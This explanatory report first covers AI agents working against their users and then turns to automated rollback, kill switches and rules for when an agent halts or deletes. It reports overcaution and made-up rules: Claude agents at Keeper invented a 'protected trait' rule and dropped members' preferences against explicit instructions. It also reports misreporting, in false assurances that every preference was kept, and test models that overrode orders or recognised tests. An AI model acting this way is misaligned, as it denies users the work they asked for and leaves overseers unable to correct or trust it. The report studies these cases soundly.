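Other models besides Opus 4 also behaved this way. Anthropic ran a classifier on 414 transcripts of automated tests to find surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly asked for. It found 58 cases for Opus 4 and between 36 and 45 for each of three other Claude models, though the Opus 4 cases were often more extreme. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude 4 You* that users quickly got models from other companies, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, to do much the same.

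Newer models still do such things in tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud or coached whistleblowers. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a scenario in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the alarm, and kept doing so after a simulated version of the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told it to stop. In this case the model clearly overrode an order, although its instructions were to "do the right thing".

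These experiments show that a model can work against the people it serves even when its provider has given it no rule to do so. They are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work, because the researchers supplied the wrongdoing and the tools, and often encouraged the model to act. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 recognised tests at significant rates, and that its written reasoning did not always show this.

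### The complaints of November 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). On November 24, Pietro Schirano, a startup founder who says he once worked for Anthropic as a contractor, wrote that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage" when people use them for machine-learning research. Pearl reports in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (2026) that Schirano had built a tool called DoNotSabotage, which sends such work to models from OpenAI or Google. He said Claude would admit to a mistake without explaining it.

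An artist who posts as Astropulse compared two models for generating pixel art. The one Claude had helped build still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while one he built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean ones after 4,000. He said Claude had ignored explicit instructions and built something other than what it described.

The most detailed complaint came from Jake Kozloski, the chief executive of Keeper, a matchmaking company whose members can state which looks they prefer in a partner. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reproduces the timeline he published. On October 15, an engineer told Claude to test every such preference, including skin tone. Five days later, Keeper's machine-learning lead said to keep them all unless they made the predictions less accurate, and Claude agreed. An hour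 later, one of Claude's helper agents labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside by default. Within another half-hour, a second helper had added skin tone to the traits set aside.

On October 22, Claude shortened an update for Keeper's leadership. The new version still said that ethnicity was excluded but no longer mentioned skin tone. Claude also told the engineer that members' skin-tone preferences would stay. Hours later, a reviewing agent wrote that a human should decide. The agent fixing the code removed the preferences anyway, and Claude reported that it had fixed "two real problems".

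On November 19, Claude drafted a message telling the lead that every preference was in. Eleven minutes later it noted that one in seven sampled members no longer had any usable preferences about looks. The next day an agent working on a different task picked up the rule.

Keeper says about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. In nearly a quarter of these cases, the code also threw out other traits, because it discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone. A member who had asked for light skin and blue eyes lost the preference for blue eyes too. Keeper is restoring the preferences, so the members' original answers evidently survived. Kozloski also said that Claude had "intentionally sabotaged" a model for estimating members' IQ, but was still collecting the logs for that claim.

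### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Arbus replied to Schirano on November 25 that the company does not degrade answers about AI research while a model is in use. He said Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills during training, such as kernel work (writing small, fast programs for AI chips). This left it roughly as capable as Opus 5.5 in that area. According to the Russian report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей*, Anthropic had described these limits in November and said they should not interfere with ordinary programming, hardware development or conventional machine-learning research.

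Two days later Arbus wrote more generally that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work". He said that it sometimes makes mistakes that other agents then find, but that this is not sabotage. He thought some of the reports looked like overcaution, Anthropic's word for a model continuing to follow restrictive rules that it made for itself during long tasks. The company had also seen this in its own work and in models without the recent training changes. He advised users to ask Claude to review and remove such rules, said that Anthropic was working to reduce the problem, and asked people with complaints for their session IDs. He also confirmed that the hidden limits had operated for the first two days after Fable 5's launch.

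Some outside evidence supports what Schirano said about training. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi points out that the evaluator METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. He finds it plausible that Anthropic weakened it on purpose, so Schirano may have noticed something real. As with the June policy, users see no notice when they run into a limit on skills. But such a limit applies to every user alike, and anyone can measure it by giving Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the same tasks. Schirano could also have run into the tendency to stop early that Anthropic measured in Mythos 5.2.

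The training limits cannot explain what happened at Keeper. Claude wrote the disputed code in October, before Fable 5.2 was released, and the commit (the saved change to the code) names Opus 5.5 as co-author. Overcaution is a better explanation. A helper agent invented a category, other agents treated it as settled, and the rule remained in place after the task it came from had ended.

### How good is the evidence?

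Kozloski first asked Neon to check Keeper's code "for subtle sabotage by Anthropic models". A model given that brief is likely to describe any faults it finds as sabotage, and Neon also later summarised the logs for the timeline. Another developer, who posts as Wappy, asked Neon to look for "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense" in Claude's work, and Neon classed 142 of 413 commits as "security theater". A neutrally worded audit that also covered code by people and other models would have provided a comparison for these findings. When the game developer Youssof Al Toukhi audited 58 unwanted policies in his game, about 40 came from AI agents, and the rest came from colleagues or from defaults that nobody had built yet.

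Besides Neon's opinion, Kozloski's case rests on four redacted exhibits that he published, including the commit and a test that accompanied it. Anthropic has not said that they are false. They are good evidence that the code dropped the preferences, but much weaker evidence of why. The same rule also discarded preferences that mentioned features the matching model did not track, such as freckles. An ideological motive would not explain that, so at least part of the damage looks like careless programming.

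Claude's admissions add no more evidence here than the PocketOS agent's confession did. One user pressed Claude about the Keeper story until it wrote "That was sabotage of that user, full stop", though it added that it could not confirm or rule out a motive. The user was asking about someone else's project, so Claude was commenting on a story. El Observador's *Anthropic niega que Claude “sabotee” trabajos* cites Drew Breunig, a startup founder, who also says that asking a model proves nothing.

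People also disagree about whether Claude acted "silently". The writer Crémieux, whom Kozloski had invited to check the logs, pointed out that Claude told the engineer on October 22 that "the fix drops those preferences". One line in the code review summary also mentioned this. Kozloski replied that no human reads every line at a company that ships about a million lines a week, and that nobody had asked for the rule.

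Crémieux is right that the word is too strong, and Keeper took a risk by leaving the review to an automated bot. But Claude had also said that the preferences would stay, and in November it drafted a message saying they were all included. A manager who read one true line and those two false assurances would not know what the program did. That is a serious fault whatever the motive, because Keeper could not correct a decision it did not know about. Some people objected to any dating service sorting members by skin tone. If Claude's training gave it reason to object, it could have refused the work openly.

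So Arbus's denial and Kozloski's complaint can both be true. An overcautious model can act against its user's instructions even if the company didn't train it to and the model didn't wish anyone harm. It is less certain whether any single agent at Keeper knowingly overrode the lead, because several agents worked on the code and each may have seen only part of the record.

### What would decide the matter

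For Keeper, the most useful evidence would be the complete logs of the agent that removed the preferences, including the instructions and notes it had received. If the agent had the lead's instruction and its reasoning shows it decided to override it, the model made its own decision against the user. If it had only a colleague's note that skin tone was protected, it acted on the colleague's mistake. The logs of November 19 would show whether the agent that drafted the false message had any record of the rule. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide, since Anthropic found that Opus 4 did not reliably mention clues that had changed its answers, but it is better than asking the agent afterwards.

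For Schirano's claim, researchers would need controlled comparisons. Astropulse's does not qualify if Arbus is right that the Neon session started from Claude's work, because Neon may then have benefited from it. A fair test would give each model the same starting code and instructions, repeat the task many times, and have people grade the results without knowing which model produced them. Changing one condition at a time would help to separate the explanations, which predict different results:

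| Explanation | Where results should suffer | Same code, presented as unrelated to AI research | After the model removes its own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider weakens answers as requests arrive | Flagged subjects, even in short tasks | Probably better | No change |
| Provider limited skills in training | Work that needs those skills | No change | No change |
| Overcaution | Long tasks on any subject | Little change | Better |
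| Model itself resists rival AI research | Work that looks like a rival's | Better | Hard to predict |

Such tests could not fully distinguish hidden limits from a model's own resistance, since both might disappear when the work looks unrelated to AI research. Only Anthropic's records show whether its software flagged or altered a request before it reached the model. The company can look up those records by session ID, but its critics would still have to trust what it reported. Guillaume Verdon, a founder who posts as Beff Jezos, therefore asked for third-party audits.

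The Keeper case would be easier to test. An engineer could restore the code as it stood on October 20 and run the same task a hundred times with skin tone and a hundred times with hair colour. The engineer could then count how often each preference disappears and how often Claude reports it.

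## Where do automated systems already halt or reverse human work?

For years Google has run software that undoes its programmers' changes without asking them, and it tracks how often the software is wrong. The company keeps its code in one shared repository, so a faulty change can hold up people on other teams. jmmv.dev's *Don't rollback rollbacks* (2018) describes the norm there as "rollback first, ask questions later". A rollback at Google, like a revert in Git, keeps the undone change on record, so its author can resubmit it.

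### From a failed test to one programmer's change

*SafeRevert* (Henderson, Kondareddy and colleagues, 2024) examines how much evidence should be required before Google's software automatically reverts a code change. Programmers at Google submit changes faster than the company can fully test each one, so it runs some tests before accepting a change and many more at intervals afterwards, on all the changes made since the last round.

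Suppose a test passed at version 100 and fails at version 140, so any of forty changes could have caused the failure. The system first rules out the changes that cannot affect the test, then runs the test at a version near the middle of those that remain. If the test passes there, a later change caused the failure, and if it fails, that change or an earlier one did. The system repeats this with the remaining changes. If the test is reliable, five runs are enough to find the one responsible change among 32.

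Many tests are "flaky", meaning they sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the code, such as an overloaded machine. One random failure can send the search into the wrong half. Google's search therefore repeats runs and weighs each result by how often that test has failed at random before. It identifies a culprit only when the calculated probability passes 99.99%. In practice, it was right 99.54% of the time.

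When Henderson and colleagues counted by change instead of by test, the accuracy fell to 77.37%. Both figures can be true because a bad change often breaks dozens of tests. In an invented example, the search reaches 1,000 conclusions and 995 are right. Those 995 may all point to the same 17 bad changes, while the five errors point to five different harmless ones. The search would then be right about only 17 of the 22 changes it flagged, or about 77%. If Google had undone every change the search flagged, it would have wrongly reversed between 20 and 130 changes a day.

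Google's rule at the time was to undo a change only if at least ten failing tests were linked to it. This avoids undoing most harmless changes but leaves in place every change that breaks nine tests or fewer. SafeRevert replaces the count with a small statistical model, far simpler than a language model, that gives each suspected change a score between 0 and 1. The score depends on how many failing tests are linked to the change, how often those tests have failed at random, how many other changes were suspected and how large the change is, but not on what the code does. The tests' history of random failure was the most useful input, so the score largely reflects how reliable the evidence against the change is.

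### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well such a system works. Precision is the share of reversed changes that had broken something, and recall is the share of all breaking changes that the system reversed. A system that reversed every suspected change would have excellent recall but poor precision, while one that did nothing would never reverse a harmless change but would have a recall of zero.

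Henderson and colleagues collected 25,137 suspected changes over about three and a half months. They used most of them to train the model and those from roughly the last two weeks, in October 2023, for the final comparison. SafeRevert would have reversed 1,823 changes correctly and 9 wrongly, a precision of 99.5%. Its recall was 55.7%, so it would have left more than four in ten breaking changes for people to handle. Over the same days, the ten-test rule would have reversed 860 changes correctly and 13 wrongly, with a recall of 26.3%.

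Nine errors in fifteen days is an average of 0.6 a day, though seven of them fell on two consecutive days. Henderson and colleagues had decided beforehand to tolerate errors in fewer than 1% of reversals, fewer than 14 errors in the final test and no more than five on any day. They chose these limits so that the two engineers on call each week could handle the complaints and investigate the causes. Basing limits on the support team's workload is reasonable among colleagues, but it would be odd if the work belonged to strangers, because that workload would not reflect their losses.

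The results also come from recorded data, since Google was still building the live system. The researchers used a second program, which reruns the tests many more times, to decide which reversals were errors. A typo in that program, ">" instead of ">=", had left some wrongly blamed changes stuck in a queue, and the researchers had to redo the study after peer review.

A year later, engineers at Google checked more than 250 reversed changes by hand during an opt-in trial. Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues (2025) report in *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* that five of the changes were not at fault, and that the checking program had wrongly confirmed two of those five. The sample is small, but it suggests that the true error rate in the 2024 study may have been noticeably higher than 0.5%.

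### What the programmer can do afterwards

A programmer whose change Google has wrongly undone still has the code, but has to work out why it was undone. Henderson and colleagues describe such programmers as having to debug other teams' tests, starting from "damning-but-incorrect evidence" against them. Some left the scheme because of this. The teams that maintain core libraries, code on which many other programs depend, opted their changes out of earlier versions of automatic reversal. Their changes can break the most tests when they are faulty, but more test failures can also be wrongly attributed to them. The opt-out therefore protected the programmers whose changes were most often wrongly reversed, but it also excluded some of the changes for which automatic reversal was most useful.

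Kondareddy and colleagues write that a broken test took one to two hours to start failing in the later round of testing, and that undoing the change took between half an hour and several hours more. A programmer might learn of the fault four hours or more after submitting the code, sometimes from the reversal itself. Their paper's main result is a method that first runs the tests most likely to fail, which cut the median time to detection from 107 minutes to 37. Google was still limiting automatic reversal to changes that broke at least ten targets (tests or programs that no longer build).

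Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, involved people more closely in reversals. Its tool Findit could carry out about eight reversals in 24 hours and prepare up to twelve. Engineers on duty, whom the project calls sheriffs, then confirmed each one, or undid it and filed a bug report against the tool. With this cap, even a badly broken Findit could make only as many mistakes in a day as a few people could check. The project has since replaced Findit with LUCI Bisection, a rewritten service for the same job.

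Reversal also leaves the original problem unsolved. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 studies, uses SafeRevert as its example of automated rollback and points out that rolling back restores a working build without fixing the fault. The change's author still has to fix it, which is one reason it matters that the undone change survives.

### When the automation is the danger

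Google also uses automation to repair, install and retire the machines in its datacentres. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, a talk by Google engineers Perot and Schulman, describes what happened when a colleague tried to send one rack of machines for disk erasure. The rack belonged to Google's content delivery network, which stores copies of web content close to users. Because of a faulty query, the automation sent every machine in that network for erasure. Users' requests slowed down, traffic congested Google's internal network, and staff spent two days cleaning up by hand. The damage would presumably have been worse if the machines had held originals instead of copies.

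In a second incident, a change in the underlying data caused a script for retiring old switches to match all the devices that spread incoming traffic across certain datacentres, and those devices kept working only by luck.

The two faults had little in common, so Perot and Schulman recommend a check that does not depend on predicting the next fault. Google has run a central checking service since 2009. Before a program reboots or retires a machine, it sends the service the machine's identity and the intended action, and gets back a yes or a no with the reason. One rule might let no more than 1% of a certain kind of device in each datacentre go out of service per hour. Another blocks work that could disturb Google's web search if the engineer on call for it has recently had an alarm. The service can also automatically refuse further upgrades when recent ones have broken something.

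SafeRevert will sometimes be wrong about whether a change is at fault, but a rate limit doesn't depend on that judgement. It would have stopped the disk erasure after a small part of the network was erased, whether the cause was a faulty query, a mistyped command or an AI agent. An engineer with a good reason to go faster, such as an urgent security fix, can override the limit, and the override expires automatically after a set time. Perot and Schulman add that the checking service can be misconfigured too, and Google gave it its own "Big Red Button".

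### Cutting off a trading firm's orders

On August 1, 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because nothing stopped its trading system. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Days before the loss, a technician had failed to copy a new program to one of eight servers. That server still held code Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a signal meant for the new program activated it. Knight had since moved the function that notified the old code when an order was complete, so the server kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes.

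Knight had many warnings, but none of them could halt trading. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and staff generally did not read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any control that would block further orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies.

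Staff then tried to reverse the change by removing the new program from the seven servers where it was working, and the old code on those servers began sending surplus orders as well. A halt would have limited the loss, but the reversal increased it because the earlier version contained the fault. Staff made this mistake under pressure and without written procedures, but an automated system that treats the previous version as safe could make it too.

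US law already required stronger controls. The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, as well as orders that look mistaken or duplicated. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) also requires the broker to keep these financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot switch them off. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule, and Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

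Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm that trades by algorithm must also be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every trading venue it uses. It must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, explains that a single decision must be enough to cancel the orders, though the firm need not have a single button for it. Compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the rules, must be able to cancel orders themselves or be in constant contact with someone who can.

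Software refuses an order that exceeds a known limit, because a person would be too slow. A person decides whether to cancel all of a firm's open orders, because doing so can hurt clients and disturb the market. Neither control reverses a completed trade. A trading venue can also cancel a member firm's orders, but only on narrow grounds. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) allows this when the firm is technically unable to delete its own orders and asks the venue to do it, when the orders are erroneous duplicates, and when the market operator or a public authority has started a suspension.

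### Removing code from other people's machines

In the examples so far, the organisation that set the rule also ran the system or had a contract with the people it affected. Antivirus software goes further, because a company decides remotely which files should stop working on millions of private machines. When the software flags a file as malicious, it usually quarantines the file by moving it to a protected folder where it cannot run. The user normally gets a message and can restore the file, but in an office the employer's administrators may allow only themselves to do so.

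People accept this partly because they installed the software to do it, and partly because quarantine, like a soft deletion, lets them restore a file. But they can only restore it if the machine still runs. In April 2010 an update from the antivirus company McAfee mistook a vital part of Windows XP for a virus. Affected computers restarted over and over or lost their network connection, so McAfee could not simply send them a correction, and technicians had to repair many of them one by one.

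The FBI has removed code from computers without their owners' consent. In early 2021 hackers used flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs organisations' email, to plant web shells on servers around the world. These small programs let an intruder send a server commands over the internet. Many owners removed them, but hundreds in the United States did not. In April a federal court in Texas gave the FBI a warrant, and agents sent commands through each web shell to copy it as evidence and then delete it from the server.

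The warrant covered the web shells of one early hacking group, which the FBI identified by their exact location on each server. The FBI did not repair the flaws in Exchange or look for other malware the hackers might have left, so an owner who did nothing more was still open to attack. The court allowed the FBI to notify owners afterwards. The FBI emailed those whose addresses it could find and asked internet providers to pass the message to the rest.

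The second, larger operation targeted PlugX, malware that hackers working for the Chinese government used to steal information, according to the US Justice Department. French police and the security company Sekoia.io found that one version of PlugX would obey a command to delete itself. Starting in August 2024, the FBI obtained nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania and used the command to remove PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The last warrant expired on January 3, 2025. The department said that the FBI had tested the command first, and that the command did not affect the machines' legitimate functions or collect their contents. The FBI notified owners through their internet providers.

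The FBI's deletions of malware are the easiest removals to defend, because almost nobody would want the code back. A deletion could be a mistake if a researcher had left an infected machine running to observe the hackers, but that would be rare. Notice to the machines' owners was weaker, since a message from the FBI about a deleted program looks much like a fraud, and some internet providers may never have forwarded it. The warrants did require a judge to consider the scope before anyone sent a command, and without them the same commands would probably have been a crime.

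### The Kindle books

In July 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles. A publisher without the US rights had put those editions on sale through Amazon's shop. Amazon had a serious reason to act, because the copies infringed copyright, and it refunded the price. Customers were still furious. They had paid for the books, the terms of sale promised them a permanent copy, and few had realised that Amazon could delete books from a device they owned. Justin Gawronski, a school student in Michigan, kept the notes he had written on *Nineteen Eighty-Four* for an assignment but lost the text they referred to.

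Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the company's solution "stupid" and apologised. In September Amazon offered customers the books back with their notes, or $30. Gawronski and another customer had sued, and under the settlement that autumn Amazon paid their lawyers $150,000. The settlement bars Amazon from remotely deleting or altering such purchases on Kindles in the United States unless the customer consents, the customer asks for a refund or fails to pay, a court or regulator orders it, or the step is reasonably necessary to protect the customer, the device or the network, for example from harmful code hidden in a book.

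Amazon had access to the Kindles in 2009, just as the FBI had access to the infected servers, and both told the owners about the removals only afterwards. The main difference is that the FBI removed an intruder's program, whereas Amazon removed something the owner had chosen and was using. Amazon also acted under a rule that customers had no reason to expect. The settlement would still let Amazon delete an infringing book if a court ordered it, so Amazon mainly gave up the right to decide such disputes alone.

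In the accepted cases, someone defined the trigger in advance, usually so narrowly that a program could apply it without weighing anyone's interests. None of these systems works from an instruction as open-ended as "protect the shared data". The table compares the systems.

| Case | Who set the rule? | What triggers it? | Can people undo it? | Who is told? | Who can appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
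| Google's automatic rollback | Google's engineers | At least ten failures traced to one change | Yes, the author can resubmit | The author, sometimes only through the reversal | The author, to the team that runs it; some teams opted out |
| Google's datacentre checks | Google's engineers | Too many machines at once, or signs of trouble | Yes, the check only refuses a request | The program or person asking, with the reason | Staff, through a temporary override |
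| US trading limits | The SEC; each broker sets its figures | An order over a limit, or one that looks mistaken | The trader can enter a new order | The trader, who sees the rejection | The trader or client, to the broker |
| EU kill function | EU law; the firm decides when to use it | An emergency, such as an algorithm out of order | New orders are possible, at a new price | The firm's staff, then affected clients | Clients, to the firm |
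| Antivirus quarantine | The software company, or an employer | A file that matches known malware or its behaviour | Usually, if the machine still runs | The user or administrator | The user, by restoring the file; its maker, to the company |
| FBI removals | A federal court, at the FBI's request | One group's web shells; one version of PlugX | Hardly relevant; the FBI copied the web shells | Owners, afterwards, often through internet providers | Owners, in court, afterwards |
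| Kindle books, 2009 | Amazon alone | A publisher without the rights | Yes, but Amazon offered it only weeks later | Customers, afterwards | Nobody in advance; two customers sued |

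## When is it better to act first and ask afterwards?

Asking a person takes time, and some damage grows during the wait. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10 million a minute. The SEC found that Knight had no control comparing the orders going into its router, the program that sends orders to the market, with the orders coming out. That comparison would have shown 212 customer orders going in and millions of orders coming out, so a program could have halted the router within seconds with little risk of a mistake. Staff could not work that fast. The unwanted shares piled up in an account that also held positions from other sources, and nobody could quickly tell where the new ones came from.

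Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. According to the security company Sophos (2026), attackers launch 88% of it outside business hours, when few people are at work. Companies pay engineers to be on call for such emergencies. Google's chapter *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of five minutes for urgent services and 30 minutes for others. A service that promises to be available 99.99% of the time may be down for only about 13 minutes in a quarter. Even a five-minute response uses more than a third of that time before the engineer begins to look for the cause.

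An engineer can answer only so many questions. Google estimates that an incident takes six hours on average, including the written report and later repairs, so it allows at most two per 12-hour shift. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person, who is sometimes unavailable and answers one question at a time. If the person is free in half of all periods and three questions are waiting, the last one waits six periods on average for an answer. They prove that no policy that considers each agent separately is always best, because answering one agent delays the others. An agent therefore can't tell from its own task how long it will wait.

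Sometimes the person an agent would ask is the one doing the damage. In February 2025, a company that hosted US government databases dismissed two brothers during an online meeting. According to the US Justice Department, they immediately set about harming the company and its customers, and deleted about 96 databases over several hours. Either brother would have said yes if an agent had asked him to confirm a deletion. But several hours is long enough to reach a manager, so the case supports asking someone else more than it supports acting without asking.

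Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, accepts that some security decisions can't wait for a person, such as slowing a burst of automated login attempts or isolating a machine that is sending out stolen data. Ghanem argues that requiring approval for each of these would give only the appearance of oversight, and that people would soon remove the requirement. Instead, an accountable person should decide beforehand which actions the machine may take, and the organisation must be able to reverse those actions within a time it can tolerate. Whoever sets these limits still has to work out when the benefit of a halt outweighs the harm.

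### A rule for halting

Take the retailer's night-time job again. Let p be the probability that the job is harmful, d the damage it does per hour if it is, t the hours until a person answers, and c the cost of a false halt. If the agent lets the job run while it waits, the expected damage is p × d × t. If it halts the job at once, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c, since the halt is a mistake only if the job was harmless. Halting first pays when

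p × d × t > (1 − p) × c

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a job is harmful, the damage is $2,000 an hour, the on-call engineer takes half an hour to answer, and halting a harmless job costs $200. Waiting for the engineer costs $900 on average (0.9 × $2,000 × 0.5), while halting first costs $20 (0.1 × $200). With the other figures unchanged, halting first costs less on average whenever the probability of harm is above one in six.

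That threshold depends heavily on how soon somebody answers:

| Time until a person answers | Damage during the wait, if the job is harmful | Halting first pays if the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $167 | 55% |
| 30 minutes | $1,000 | 17% |
| 8 hours | $16,000 | 1.2% |

With a threshold of 1.2%, an agent would halt anything slightly odd overnight, and if harmful jobs are rare, nearly all of those halts would be false. The last row also assumes that a false halt costs $200 however long it lasts, which is seldom true. If a stopped job instead costs $400 per hour, the damage and the cost of a false halt both grow in proportion to the wait, so the threshold is one in six whether the engineer answers in five minutes or eight hours. A longer wait strengthens the case for halting only if it increases the damage by a larger proportion than the cost of a false halt, as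 it does when part of that cost is fixed.

This kind of calculation predates AI agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and could open the calendar unprompted. LookOut acted if the probability was above an upper threshold, did nothing if it was below a lower one, and asked the user if it was in between. Asking took little time because the user was already at the screen.

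At 2 a.m. the agent will probably ask in any case, so it has to choose whether to let the job run or pause it until the answer comes. In the model of Wang and colleagues, an agent may keep searching the records while it waits for an answer, and withdraw its question if it finds the answer itself. The retailer's agent could likewise find the legal department's email at 2:20 and restart the job itself, which would reduce the harm from the false halt.

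The number most likely to be wrong is p. An agent's "90% sure" is useful only if about nine in ten such judgments are right. The agent at the retailer has seen the blanks but not the email. When the cause is unclear, the agent should prefer a halt to a reversal, because a reversal increased the loss at Knight. Staff there could have disconnected the router without knowing what was wrong with it, as long as they knew which system was sending the orders.

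### What a deletion adds

Suppose the agent has halted the job and is considering deleting the job's code as well, and that a wrongful deletion would cost $50,000. The halt has already stopped the damage, so deletion would prevent nothing further. At p = 0.9, deletion would add an expected cost of 0.1 × $50,000, or $5,000. Even if the agent were 99% sure, deletion would add $500. Urgency supports halting the job, but it can't justify the deletion once the job has stopped.

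The job is due to start again at 3 a.m. Switching off its schedule prevents that, and the colleague can switch the schedule back on in the morning.

Deletion is therefore justified only when the code does harm merely by continuing to exist. The web shells that the FBI removed from email servers are an example, because an intruder could use one at any moment and there was no running job to halt. By the same arithmetic, at p = 0.9 and a cost of $50,000 for a wrongful deletion, deletion is worthwhile only if leaving harmful code in place would do more than about $5,600 of further damage and no milder step would prevent that damage.

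The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar question in *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908). City inspectors wanted to destroy 47 barrels of poultry, which they called rotten, without a hearing. The storage company replied that there was no emergency, because the poultry would keep unchanged for three months, and that destroying it would also destroy the evidence that it was sound. The Court sided with the city. It reasoned that food unfit to eat and kept for sale was "in itself a nuisance", and that holding it until a hearing might require a guard, who would cost money and might fail. The owner could sue afterwards, and the inspectors would then have to prove that the food had been bad. But the Court called it arbitrary for the inspectors to shut down the whole warehouse until they got the poultry.

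The Court's practical reason is much weaker for code. An agent can quarantine a file at almost no cost, as antivirus software does, and this preserves evidence of whether the agent was right. Permanent deletion is easier to defend when keeping a copy is itself dangerous, as with a stolen list of customers' card numbers.

### GuardedAct

An agent seldom knows the dollar figures that these comparisons need. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) instead uses two scores, one for blast radius and one for reversibility. Its system, GuardedAct, repairs online services made of many small programs that depend on one another. A language model receives a diagnosis of the fault and can propose five kinds of repair: restarting a service, draining it of traffic, shifting its traffic elsewhere, limiting the rate of requests, or rolling back a configuration.

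GuardedAct first tries each repair on a simplified copy of the system, which replays the last five minutes of data and simulates the next 60 seconds. It counts a service as degraded if its slowest responses take over 50% longer than before, or if its error rate rises by more than five percentage points. For each service within three links of the repaired one, it multiplies the share of simulated time the service spends degraded by the traffic the service carries. It then adds up the results to get the repair's blast radius.

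Reversibility runs from 0 to 1. Cai and colleagues set it at 0.90 for a configuration rollback and 0.10 for a restart, with the other three repairs in between, after labelling 30 recoveries by hand. The low score for restarts is a reminder that even a brief stop can lose whatever a program held in memory. GuardedAct then calculates its confidence that someone could safely undo the repair:

confidence = 1 − (blast radius ÷ largest blast radius) × (1 − reversibility)

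GuardedAct carries out a repair automatically if the repair's confidence score is 0.6 or more, and otherwise refers it to a person. For example, a configuration rollback with half the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed in the same incident scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.95 and goes ahead. A restart with the same radius scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.55, so a person has to decide.

The researchers tested GuardedAct by causing five kinds of fault, including a memory leak and an invalid setting, in a social network application built for experiments. They repeated each fault 100 times, for 500 trials, and compared GuardedAct with three simpler methods. Collateral damage is the share of previously unaffected services that the repair degraded.

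| | Model acts directly | Fixed rulebook | Model limited to the five repairs | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered within 5 minutes | 64% | 66% | 78% | 87.4% |
| Collateral damage | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Average time to recovery | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Failed repairs successfully undone | 55% | 62% | 70% | 90% |
| Actions referred to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

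More than half of the reduction in collateral damage came from limiting the model to five kinds of repair, before any scoring. The rest depended partly on people, who had to decide on 35% of the actions. Recovery took 61 seconds on average, which left little time for anyone to read an alert, so the researchers presumably treated human review as almost instant. If an engineer had needed Google's typical five minutes to respond, those trials would have missed the deadline for counting as recovered. The experiment is good evidence that checking repairs first reduces damage, but it does not measure the harm caused by waiting for a person.

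Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the rate of harm from 12% to below 2%, but recovery fell from 94% to 65% and the share of actions referred to a person rose from 5% to 80%. Yet removing the threshold altogether also reduced recovery, by 14 to 20 percentage points. These results are consistent only if the few actions that GuardedAct still stops at 0.3 do most of the damage.

### Where the score fails

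Deletion is not one of the five repairs, so GuardedAct as published can't delete anything. A company could easily add it, but the formula would then give poor protection. A permanent deletion has a reversibility of 0. If its radius is 0.3 of the largest, it scores 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.70 and goes ahead without approval. Any irreversible act passes if its radius is at most 0.4 of the largest, because the formula lets a small radius offset irreversibility.

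The blast radius is also a poor measure of what a deletion does. It counts only slow responses and errors during the simulation. Deleting a backup causes neither, so its radius would be zero and its score a perfect 1.00, even though the company might lose all its data the next time it needed the backup.

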